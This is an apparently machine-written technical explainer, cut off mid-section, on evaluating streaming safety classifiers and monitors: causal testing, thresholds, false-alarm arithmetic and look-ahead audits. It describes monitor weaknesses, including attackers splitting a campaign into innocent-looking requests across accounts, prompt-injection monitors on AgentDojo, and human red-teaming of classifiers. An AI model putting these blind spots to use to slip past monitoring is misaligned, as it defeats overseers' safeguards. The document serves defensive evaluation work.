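# Causal evaluation of streaming safety classifiers: testing decisions made without sight of what comes next

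## What a streaming safety classifier knows when it must decide

A safety classifier is a model that reads the requests people send to an AI system, or the system's replies, and judges whether they are harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes classifiers as small AI models that scan active conversations, and it uses one to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and show a banner pointing to helplines. Other classifiers block the request or cut off the answer. Research papers also call them guards, guardrails, filters or monitors. Many output a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the operator has set.

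Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, and new requests keep arriving. A streaming safety classifier therefore has to allow or block before the rest of the answer exists and before the next request has come in. A causal evaluation tests the classifier under the same restriction, so each decision rests only on what had arrived when it was due. "Causal" refers here to time order, as it does in signal processing, rather than to cause and effect.

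### Two streams

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The growing response is called a token stream, and the part written so far is a prefix. A classifier that sees only a prefix can block a safe response or miss a harmful one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that blocks a response at the last word of "how to overdose", although the passage is about preventing overdoses. It also discusses jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. In these cases, the tokens often look innocent one by one, and the harmful intent is clear only from the full context.

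The second stream consists of requests, from one user or from many. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who serves tens of thousands of users and must allow or refuse each request as it arrives. An attacker can spread the evidence across accounts. The paper cites a real campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. The tool's maker later reconstructed the campaign from separate sessions.

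The streams nest, since every request in the second sets off a response of the first kind. A classifier may watch either or both.

### The causal protocol

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, supply a compact notation. Call the user's query x and the tokens of the response y₁, y₂ and so on. The information available after step t is

Fₜ = σ(x, y₁, …, yₜ)

The σ comes from probability theory and stands for everything that one can work out from the items in the brackets. If s is the classifier's score and η its threshold, the decision at step t is

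dₜ = 1 (block) if s(x, y₁, …, yₜ) ≥ η, and dₜ = 0 (release) otherwise.

A test follows the causal protocol when each dₜ is a function of Fₜ alone and the tester fixes dₜ before showing the classifier yₜ₊₁. The tester can check the first condition by running the classifier on two responses that share their first t tokens and then differ. Unless the classifier is randomized, its decisions up to step t must be the same on both. The definition also applies to a request stream, with requests in place of tokens. In that case, what has arrived includes the classifier's record of earlier requests from any sender.

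The same rule applies to the timing of the checks. Yu and colleagues require each check to happen at a "stopping time", meaning that the choice to check now may depend only on what is already there. A classifier can therefore check at every full stop, but not halfway through the response, because nobody knows where halfway is until the response has ended. The two extreme schedules are checking after every token and checking once at the end. The check at the end is causal because it uses nothing from the future, but if the user has watched the text appear, it comes too late to block anything.

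A streaming classifier may forecast how a response will continue, as long as it bases the forecast only on the prefix. When the fast first stage of FreoStream raises an alarm, a second stage writes a short prediction of the continuation and uses it to judge the prefix. The decision would no longer be causal if the second stage saw the real continuation. During training, Wang and colleagues did use real continuations to filter out poor examples, which does no harm as long as the training examples include no test responses.

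Video researchers had written this rule down some years earlier for online action detection, the task of spotting an action in footage as it happens. *Rethinking Online Action Detection in Untrimmed Videos* (Baptista-Ríos, López-Sastre and colleagues, 2019; journal volume 2020) states that "detections must be causal", meaning that they are made without seeing later footage. It lists this as an established property of the task, so the idea is older than the paper. The paper adds that a method may not revisit past detections and that nobody may apply a threshold to the scores afterwards. These additions are at least as useful for text as the causal rule. The researchers had noticed that earlier studies ran online methods through whole videos and then computed an offline metric over all the annotations at once.

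### Offline scoring

In offline scoring, the classifier judges finished items whole, in any order, and usually gives one verdict per item. A current example is *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It was produced in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own classifiers were among those tested. Each classifier read the same 7,232 stored prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat (real messages to a public chatbot), 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words in them. Each prompt got one label, safe or unsafe. The testers scored no responses, and they left the response slot empty in any classifier template that had one.

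Shuffling the leaderboard's prompts would not change any score for a classifier without memory. This is not a flaw in itself, because a prompt is complete when it arrives, so judging it alone involves no look-ahead, meaning the use of information that arrives after the decision is due. But the leaderboard does not test how classifiers handle half-written responses, later messages in a conversation, or services where yesterday's requests bear on today's. Artificial Analysis itself says that guardrail benchmarks should come to cover multi-turn conversations and tool calls, among other things.

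Look-ahead becomes a problem when stored, finished responses are used to test a claim about live use. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) puts streaming and offline scores in the same tables. It runs its own classifiers in a simulated stream, one token at a time, and takes the offline classifiers' scores from earlier publications. A column marks which models can moderate during generation, and a reader who skips it will mistake the rows for results of a single test.

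The choice of threshold can also leak information from later items, though less obviously. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, reports that for two widely used classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, the F1 score (a summary of accuracy, defined below) peaks at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the customary 0.5. Anyone who picks 0.1 on this basis and reports the peak has used the labels of the whole test set to decide about its first item. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes tuning each model to its own best operating point before comparison as common practice, but uses 0.5 for every model instead. This avoids the leak, but 0.5 is arbitrary and, given the South-East Asian results, may greatly understate how well some classifiers perform. *Prompt Injection Detection is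 Regime-Dependent* (2026) takes a better approach, choosing each model's threshold on separate validation data and keeping it fixed for every test. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard avoids the problem because it uses plain safe-or-unsafe labels.

### What a causal test has to fix beforehand

Five settings need to be in writing before the first item arrives.

- What the classifier sees. It may read only the request, only the response, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a pair of classifiers, one for the input and one for the streamed output, with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the output in the context of the input. The exchange version cost about 50% more to run, and human attackers found only one universal jailbreak against it, after 100 hours.
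- How often it decides. In a timing test by Yu and colleagues the average response had 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks, which makes 160 decisions, 16 or one, depending on the schedule.
- What it remembers. Some classifiers keep nothing from one request to the next; the monitor of Brown and colleagues groups similar requests from all accounts. With memory, it also matters whether the test starts from an empty store.
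- Its threshold. If the classifier has no memory, a tester can store the scores and draw the results for all thresholds later, because no score depends on the threshold. Brown and colleagues did this for the ordinary monitor in their comparison. For their own monitor they ran a separate replay for each setting, since its clustering thresholds determine what is in memory when the next request comes.
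- The deadline, which is the moment the service releases the text or serves the request.

What counts as look-ahead depends on when the service releases text to the user. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of the response until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks to the user at once, scans them in the background and blocks only the chunks that follow a detection. The same classifier with the same scores therefore lets different text through in the two modes.

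A buffer also lets the classifier see some later text before it decides. SentGuard hides one sentence from the user, checks it while the language model writes the next one, and then releases it. The decision about the first word of that sentence can therefore legitimately use the last word, since neither has left the server. A test is not causal if it gives a classifier the whole sentence when the real service would already have shown the first word.

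Some checks run after the response has been released, so they can fairly use the whole answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it has responded. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this assessment is passive monitoring, and separate real-time safeguards still handle blocking. Figures from such a check should not be listed in the same column as those of a classifier that has to decide before release.

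### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier has judged 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless responses | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of harmless items that are not flagged, which is 98% here. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 40 of 59, or about 68%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which gives about 73%. Recall and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, but precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful items are in the sample and fall as those items become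 rarer.

These definitions don't specify what counts as one item. A streaming classifier gives many verdicts on one response, so a tester needs a rule for combining them. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses a first-alarm rule, counting an example as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time. SentGuard applies the same rule in its streaming false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags at any prefix. Brown and colleagues use different units for recall and FPR. They count an attack campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, while their FPR is the share of benign conversations with a refusal. Their recall therefore measures how many campaigns the monitor caught, but many harmful requests may have gone through before the first denial.

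### Five messages, with and without look-ahead

The following conversation and its scores are made up. The threshold is fixed in advance at 0.5. Annotators read all five messages before labeling each one. The classifier scores each message twice, first from the conversation up to that point and then from the complete conversation.

| Message | Label | Causal score | Causal verdict | Look-ahead score | Look-ahead verdict |
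|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I've just moved in. How do I get talking to the neighbours? | harmless | 0.02 | allow | 0.06 | allow |
| 2. What's a friendly way to find out when the couple next door go on holiday? | harmful | 0.30 | allow | 0.88 | block |
| 3. What can I cook for four people tonight? | harmless | 0.01 | allow | 0.01 | allow |
| 4. Will lasagne keep until tomorrow? | harmless | 0.01 | allow | 0.01 | allow |
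| 5. They leave on Friday. How do I get in at the back without setting off their alarm? | harmful | 0.95 | block | 0.95 | block |

The second message looks like small talk until the fifth shows that it was preparation for a burglary. Counted by message, recall is one in two under the causal protocol and two in two with look-ahead, and the false positive rate is zero in both cases. Counted by conversation, the two methods tie because each raises an alarm somewhere. The tie doesn't reflect the practical difference in a live service, where the answer to message 2 has already gone out when message 5 arrives and blocking message 5 can't retract it.

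A tester could also reach full recall in the causal column by lowering the threshold to 0.25 after seeing the scores. Each verdict would still seem to rest only on earlier messages, but the tester would have chosen the threshold knowing how the conversation ended. An operator who had set 0.25 beforehand would also have blocked new neighbours who ask the same thing with no burglary in mind. The test misses these false positives because this conversation includes no such neighbours.

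Look-ahead can also make the FPR look lower than it is. Suppose message 5 had said that the two households were going to collect each other's post, and a stricter classifier had scored message 2 at 0.60 when it came in. The live service would have refused a harmless question. An evaluation that scored message 2 with the whole conversation in view would give it a lower score and not count the false alarm.

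Annotators may use hindsight when they label messages. They are right to mark message 2 as harmful, because the answer to it helps a burglar. But a causal classifier can't see what comes next, so it can't achieve full recall by message if it lets through ordinary questions about the neighbours' holidays.

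## The arithmetic of repeated checks and rare harm

A streaming classifier may check one response hundreds of times, and under the first-alarm rule a single high score flags it. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the scores at successive checks. The response counts as flagged by check t exactly when the running maximum

Mₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ)

has reached the threshold η. A maximum can't fall when another score joins the list, so a response that counts as flagged at check 50 still counts as flagged at check 500. The totals for a test set behave in the same way. As the classifier reads on, the share of harmful responses it has flagged can only rise or stay level, and so can the share of harmless ones. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, prove this for detectors of AI-generated video, but nothing in the proof depends on video.

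Recall under the first-alarm rule therefore means little without the FPR. A classifier that ignored the text and flagged one token in a thousand at random would flag 39% of 500-token responses, whether harmful or harmless, so its recall and FPR at that length would both be 39%. If the harmful responses in the test set were 1,000 tokens long and the harmless ones 100, it would flag 63% of the harmful and 10% of the harmless, and would appear to distinguish them only because their lengths differed.

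### Five hundred chances of a false alarm

Suppose a classifier raises a false alarm with probability p at each check of a harmless response, and suppose the checks are independent. It stays silent through all n checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

FPR per response = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless response, and the checks are independent, a classifier that makes 500 checks per response will flag about 39% of harmless responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). To flag only 0.1% of them, the false positive rate per check would have to be about two in a million.

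Real checks are not independent, because the prefix at token 301 contains the whole prefix at token 300. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of monitors that read a language model's internal activations, gives limits that hold under any kind of dependence. With n checks per response, each with false-alarm rate p, the share of responses with at least one false alarm is at least p and at most np (or 1, if np is larger). For 500 checks at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 50%. The share is lowest when each response has either 500 false alarms or none, and highest when no response has more than one.

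Overlapping text pushes the rate towards the low end. If scores moved together in blocks of 20 tokens, 500 checks would amount to 25 independent ones, and the rate would be about 2.5%. Subject matter has a similar effect. Suppose one harmless response in 200 is about drug doses, and the classifier fires on 20% of the tokens in those responses and nowhere else. The rate per token is still 0.1%, but the rate per response is about 0.5%, and people asking about drug doses get all the false alarms.

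A rate per token therefore sets only very wide limits on the rate per response, and more token-level data won't narrow them. Measuring the rate per response requires counting responses, as SentGuard does for its streaming FPR.

### Setting the threshold on whole harmless responses

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using the running maximum. The operator collects harmless responses like those the service will produce, runs the classifier on every prefix of each one, and keeps only the highest score from each response. For a target FPR of α, the operator sets the threshold just high enough that at most a share α of these maxima reach it. Because each response contributes only one number, the operator doesn't need to model how the checks depend on each other.

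Cakiroglu and colleagues show that a threshold set on end-of-stream maxima gives the same false-alarm rate when the alarm can go off at any point in the stream, because a harmless stream sets off an alarm if and only if its final maximum is over the threshold. They also show that the false-alarm rate can exceed 10% if the operator sets a separate threshold for each prefix length so that exactly 10% of harmless streams are over it at that length, although this looks more careful. Suppose 100 harmless streams are checked twice. At the first check, ten are over the threshold of 0.4. By the second check the maxima have grown, and the threshold that leaves ten streams over it is 0.7. If only four of the first ten are among them, the classifier has flagged 16 streams in all, even though only 10% were over the threshold at each check.

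A finite sample needs a small correction, and risk control supplies it. Risk control is a family of methods for choosing a threshold on labeled data so that a stated error rate stays below a limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply two versions to streaming monitors. For false alarms, the version called conformal risk control amounts to this: with n harmless calibration responses, of which the threshold flags k, choose the lowest threshold for which

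(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the next, unseen response, which is assumed to be a false alarm. With 999 calibration responses and a 1% target, the threshold may flag nine of them. With a 0.1% target it may flag none, and with 998 responses no threshold qualifies for the 0.1% target.

This version controls the error on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set can end up above the target. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use the same counting rule for monitors that warn when an AI agent is about to fail its task. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues with tools, they calibrated to a 10% target on 718 successful runs. On 718 fresh successful runs, all 18 trained monitors had false-alarm rates above 10%, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on the warning window. The monitors shared one calibration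 set and one test set, so this is closer to a single unlucky draw than to 18 separate failures, but an operator also has only one calibration set.

The stricter version puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. The target then holds for all but a small share δ (say 5%) of possible calibration sets. This raises the threshold and lowers recall, and the operator usually needs more calibration data.

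Both versions can limit missed harm instead if the operator calibrates them on harmful responses rather than harmless ones. The operator then takes the highest threshold that still catches enough of the harmful responses and accepts the resulting FPR. A single threshold can't generally satisfy limits on both missed harm and FPR. Both versions also assume that live traffic resembles the calibration data. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' video experiments, the FPR stayed at its target when the real clips matched the calibration clips and rose above it when they didn't.

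### A running likelihood ratio

Taking the maximum keeps only the worst score, so five fairly high scores in a row count for no more than the highest of them. An e-process accumulates the evidence across scores, and its false-alarm guarantee holds regardless of the response's length.

The e-process of interest here is a likelihood ratio. After t checks, compute

Eₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | harmful) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | harmless),

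which measures how much better the scores so far fit a harmful response than a harmless one. It starts at 1, and the rule is to raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

Suppose each check gives either a high or a low score, independently of the others, and high scores occur in 10% of checks on harmless responses and 40% of checks on harmful ones. A high score then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. On a harmless response the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio's expected value stays the same from one check to the next. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

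Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. On harmless responses, the probability that Eₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If we freeze the ratio when it first reaches 1/α, the game stays fair, so the ratio's average over harmless responses is still at most 1. If a share q of those responses reach 1/α, they contribute at least q/α to that average, so q can be at most α.

For α = 1%, the alarm goes off at 100. In the toy case, four high scores in a row are enough to set it off (4⁴ = 256), and for α = 0.1% it takes five (4⁵ = 1,024). The first-alarm rule could not get close to either target with such crude scores, because 65% of harmless responses contain at least one high score within ten checks.

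Accumulating scores slows detection when the harm starts late. After 20 low scores, the toy ratio has fallen to about 0.0003, and it then takes ten high scores in a row to reach 100. A ratio designed for responses that turn harmful partway through would fall less, but designing it requires knowing, or learning from data, how such responses usually develop.

Nobody knows the two probabilities in the fraction, so they have to be estimated. Schirmer and colleagues describe how an existing monitor, the e-valuator, does this. For every check number t, it trains a separate model to estimate, from the scores so far, the probability that the response is fine. It then converts this probability into a ratio using the base rate in the calibration data. Monitoring responses of up to T steps therefore requires T trained models and calibration data with enough responses of each length, while a single threshold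 requires neither.

The guarantee also weakens when the ratio is estimated, because Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio, whose average on harmless responses never grows. The estimated ratios come from separate models with separate errors, and the alarm responds to the largest of them. One variant, e-valuator-anytime, keeps the alarm level at 1/α despite these errors. The other, e-valuator-PAC, uses the remedy from the previous section. It takes a further set of good responses, records the highest estimated ratio on each, and sets the alarm level from those maxima with a confidence margin.

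### Plain thresholds against e-processes

Schirmer and colleagues compared both e-valuators with the two risk-controlled thresholds, giving all four monitors the same scores and calibration data. In the first experiment, the monitors had to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems as a language model wrote them step by step. A separate model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%.

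Across ten repetitions, all the monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets except e-valuator-anytime, which exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. It also caught the most wrong solutions at low targets, but its excess false alarms make that lead hard to trust. E-valuator-PAC caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter threshold. The thresholds raised the alarm roughly halfway through the solution, and the e-valuators much later.

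In the harm experiments, the plain thresholds had the highest recall on FineHarm, a set of single responses with harm labels for individual tokens. On conversations in which human testers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, e-valuator-PAC had the highest recall. The thresholds were faster on both datasets. Recall depended more on the classifier than on the alarm rule. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained on that dataset's own token labels, but stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, where the general-purpose Llama Guard supplied the scores.

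A further test on Mistral's mathematics supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the scoring model with a signal the language model already produces, its confidence in its least certain token. At a 30% false-alarm target, recall dropped from over 90% to about 50%, whichever alarm rule they used.

These results favor the plain threshold as a default because it takes less compute, is quicker, and catches about as much. They don't show which method is better for large services, because the confidence test used targets from 5% to 50%, and a service where harm is rare needs a rate far below 5%. At such low rates, an e-process might do relatively better because a single extreme score is weak evidence, or its estimation errors might matter more.

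### Budgets that no threshold can meet

All of these methods assume that the operator can find a threshold for any target. Sometimes no threshold meets the target, because too many harmless items tie for the highest score.

A classifier might round its scores to two decimals and give 1.00 at some point to 3% of harmless responses. With the threshold at 1.00, the FPR is 3%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so no setting gives an FPR of 1%. The share of harmless responses tied at the top score can be called the saturation floor. More checks raise it, because each one is another chance to reach the top score. A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" is the extreme case, because its saturation floor equals its FPR.

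This floor affected PrefixGuard. Its main monitor is a small neural network that reads the steps of an agent's run and gives a finely graded risk score. To make the monitor easier to inspect, Huang and colleagues also converted it into a finite-state machine, which is in one of a few numbered states after each step, each with a fixed risk score. For WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, they had 136 successful runs for calibration. At a 10% target, the rule allowed 12 of those runs to exceed the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the machine, passed through the riskiest state. The threshold therefore had to be higher than that state's score, which was the highest the machine could produce.

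The machine never raised an alert in any of the paper's 12 tabulated WebArena results, or in 13 of the 21 for SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks. The neural network did raise alerts, because its highest scores on the 136 runs were almost all different and the threshold could be set between them. In a 96-step SkillsBench run where an agent translates a program from Python to Scala, the network first raised an alert at step 3. The machine entered its riskiest state at step 83 but never raised an alert, because 36 of the 301 successful calibration runs (12%) had also entered that state.

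On WebArena, the silent machines kept 90% to 97% of the network's average precision, which measures how well the scores rank dangerous moments above safe ones. Average precision doesn't show that a monitor never raises an alert. Neither does the false-alarm rate, which is a perfect 0% for a silent monitor. To catch this failure, a tester has to check recall at the chosen threshold or count the alerts.

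Limited numerical precision can also hide the problem. For a rival type of state machine, Huang and colleagues set the threshold at the next representable number above the tied scores. Their original comparison used 32-bit numbers, which were not precise enough to distinguish the threshold from those scores. Tied scores therefore counted as alerts, which inflated both recall and the false-alarm rate in several runs until the researchers switched to 64-bit numbers.

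Finer scores lower the floor. When Huang and colleagues let the SkillsBench machines keep 80 to 167 states instead of 9 to 14, the number of silent machines fell from 13 of 24 to one. This made the machines somewhat harder to read, though readability had been the reason for building them. An operator could also flag a random subset of the tied runs, but that would treat users with identical scores differently.

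### One million requests, 100 of them harmful

Even a threshold that exactly meets its target can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90%. The table compares this traffic with a balanced benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests at two false-positive rates.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision | F1 |
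|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, 1% FPR | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Live traffic, 0.1% FPR | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 15% |
| Balanced benchmark, 1% FPR | 900 | 10 | 98.9% | 94% |

The first and last rows describe the same classifier at the same threshold. On the benchmark, 99 of 100 alarms are right, but on live traffic a reviewer would go through about 112 flagged requests to find one harmful one.

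The relation is easiest to see in odds:

harmful : harmless among flagged items = (recall / FPR) × (harmful : harmless in the traffic).

With a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 90. Those odds rise from 1:1 to 90:1 in balanced data, but only from 1:9,999 to about 1:111 in the live traffic. For half of the alarms in live traffic to be correct at the same recall, the classifier would need an FPR of about 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless requests.

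The factor also shows why repeated checks work so badly when harm is rare. If each of the million requests produces a 500-token response, and the classifier has the 39% false-positive rate from the independent case, it flags about 394,000 harmless responses. Precision is then about 0.02%, even at 90% recall.

F1 doesn't carry over from the benchmark because it depends on precision, which depends on the base rate. Even the ranking of two classifiers by F1 can reverse. If classifier A has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and classifier B has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, A has the higher F1 on balanced data, 95% against 89%. On the million requests, A raises about 50,000 false alarms and B about 1,000, which gives F1 scores of 0.4% and 14%. Choosing a threshold for the best F1 on balanced data causes the same problem, since it accepts a false alarm rate that barely lowers F1 on the benchmark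 but produces far too many false alarms in the service.

Average precision also depends on the base rate. In the PrefixGuard experiments, the neural network scored 0.84 on WebArena and 0.70 on τ²-Bench when the task was to warn within three steps of the end. But at a 10% false-alarm target, it detected 51% of failed runs on WebArena and nearly all of them on τ²-Bench. Its average precision was higher on WebArena partly because about 30% of the moments in that test called for a warning, compared with 9% on τ²-Bench, and a random scorer's average precision equals that share.

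Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask developers of fraud detectors to report precision under a stated deployment base rate. Developers of safety classifiers could do the same without extra effort. If they publish recall and FPR, readers can calculate precision for their own base rate. Recall would still have to be measured on a labeled test, because operators can only estimate how many harmful requests go unflagged in live traffic.

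### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The FPR determines whether a classifier is usable, so it is natural to compare classifiers by their recall at an FPR fixed in advance. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including those no operator would use.

A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no harmful items at a 5% false-positive rate. This happens if every harmful item scores above 92% of the harmless items but below the other 8%. Something close to this happened in one of Gao's tests, on the AgentDojo benchmark. An AI agent read a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and a monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would follow them. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set beforehand to target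 a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

Gao's other figures are less dramatic. A monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64% at the 5% target. Another, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had a lower AUROC (0.935) but a higher recall (72%), though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither monitor predicts harm itself, and the 5% target is 50 times the 0.1% in the million-request example. For the same scores, recall at 0.1% can't be higher than at 5%, and it is probably much lower for many classifiers.

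Even a threshold chosen on separate data can miss its target false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao set for a 10% rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

### What one alarm covers

To interpret a false-positive rate, readers need to know what counts as one item and how long the classifier watches it. Gao's AgentDojo figures are per security case. The agent makes ten attempts at each case, and an alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the whole case. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of cases would have at least one after ten attempts, and 64% would after 20. The ten-attempt figures suit a system that retries its tasks. The figures would be different for a system that tries only once, and Gao says that neither set can substitute for the other.

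Chat services must also choose whether to measure false alarms per response, per conversation or per account. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses may interrupt up to 2% of harmless conversations with 20 responses each. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt 63% of users who receive 1,000 harmless responses in a year at least once. An operator who blocks single responses will care most about the rate per response, while one who suspends accounts after any alarm needs the rate per account.

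A threshold set for the running maximum on responses of up to 500 tokens has no guarantee for responses of 5,000, which give the maximum far more opportunities to cross it. The true e-process does not have this problem, but its estimated version needs calibration data at the longer lengths. Reported performance also depends on which alerts are counted. PrefixGuard's main results exclude alerts at the last step of a run because they come too late to be warnings. A monitor that often fires at the last step of successful runs therefore looks better than it would if every alert counted.

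Gao proposes that developers fix in writing, before a test, the unit of an alarm, the prediction target, the timing, the source of the threshold and the burden of an alarm. This must happen early because the ten attempts in each case in his data resemble each other, so they don't count as ten independent observations. A dataset with thousands of rows may contain only a few dozen independent cases.

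### How many harmless items a claim needs

Suppose a classifier's true FPR is α. The chance that it raises no false alarm on m independent harmless items is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is no higher than α, a tester who has seen no false alarm needs this chance to be 5% or less, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

Gao uses the same inequality for the smallest calibration set that can support a threshold.

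| Claimed FPR | Harmless items needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single false alarm raises the last figure to about 4,740. In the million-request example, half of the alarms would be correct at an FPR of 0.009%. Showing that a classifier's FPR is that low requires about 33,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

Many tests are too small to support the claims people want to make from them. XSTest, which is part of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, has 450 prompts. Even if all of them were harmless and a classifier passed every one, the result would only support a claim that the FPR is at most about 0.7%. In Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web tasks, the calibration data contained 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% target. In that situation, Gao sets no threshold, so the policy raises no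 alarms. He counts the resulting FPR of zero as an abstention, because a switched-off classifier would get the same figure.

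## Audits that measure how much look-ahead inflates a score

A test with plenty of harmless items and a threshold fixed in advance still gives an inflated score if later information reaches the classifier by some other route. Researchers measure the inflation by running the same system with and without that information. The best measurements of look-ahead come from malware detection and document retrieval. Two audits from 2026 examine safety classifiers, but neither isolates look-ahead in the strict sense. In one, the classifier read text that no deployed classifier would receive, and in the other, the classifier's verdicts depended on the order of the requests.

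### Malware classifiers that learned from later samples

Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99 when *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known ones, Drebin and MaMaDroid, in date order. The dataset contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The usual test at the time was ten-fold cross-validation, in which the tester shuffles the apps into ten parts and judges each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. Malware comes in families of similar apps, so the training parts usually contain relatives of the test apps, including some that appeared later.

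| Test, with 10% malware throughout | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on malware from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Some of the drop from the first row may come from having less training data rather than from removing look-ahead, because cross-validation trains on nine tenths of three years of data, while the realistic test trains on a single year.

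Pendlebury and colleagues drew up three constraints for a fair test:

- Every training item is older than every test item.
- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they call.
- The share of malware in the test matches the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

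Violating the third constraint, which requires a realistic class share, can hide a time leak. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.97 in the shuffled test and 0.96 in the correct time order, so the order seemed to make little difference. But a classifier that labeled every app as malware would score 2 × 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.95, on such data. MaMaDroid's best published figures came from a test of roughly this kind. With the dates and class share corrected, its F1 was 0.32.

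The corrections also changed which classifier looked best. To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculated the score f for each month and took the area under the resulting curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1,

where N is the number of months. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1. Over two years in date order, a neural network came first with 0.64, ahead of Drebin with 0.58 and MaMaDroid with 0.32.

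An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from five years, still training only on apps from 2014. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 in the shuffled test to 0.47 in date order, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The network, which had done best over two years, now did worse than Drebin, although the researchers had also cut the number of input features. Drawing malware and harmless apps from different periods lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30, below the realistic 0.47 from the date-ordered test. Breaking a time constraint therefore makes a score unreliable but doesn't always raise it.

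### A memory built from the whole log

In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured look-ahead with a cleaner design. They studied data discovery, in which a system finds the tables and text passages needed to answer a request. Some of these systems store what earlier requests retrieved in a memory and use it to rank later results. To test how such a system would have performed last year, a tester may freeze the document collection as it was then but build the memory from the complete request log.

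The researchers ran each test request, number i in the stream, with two memories:

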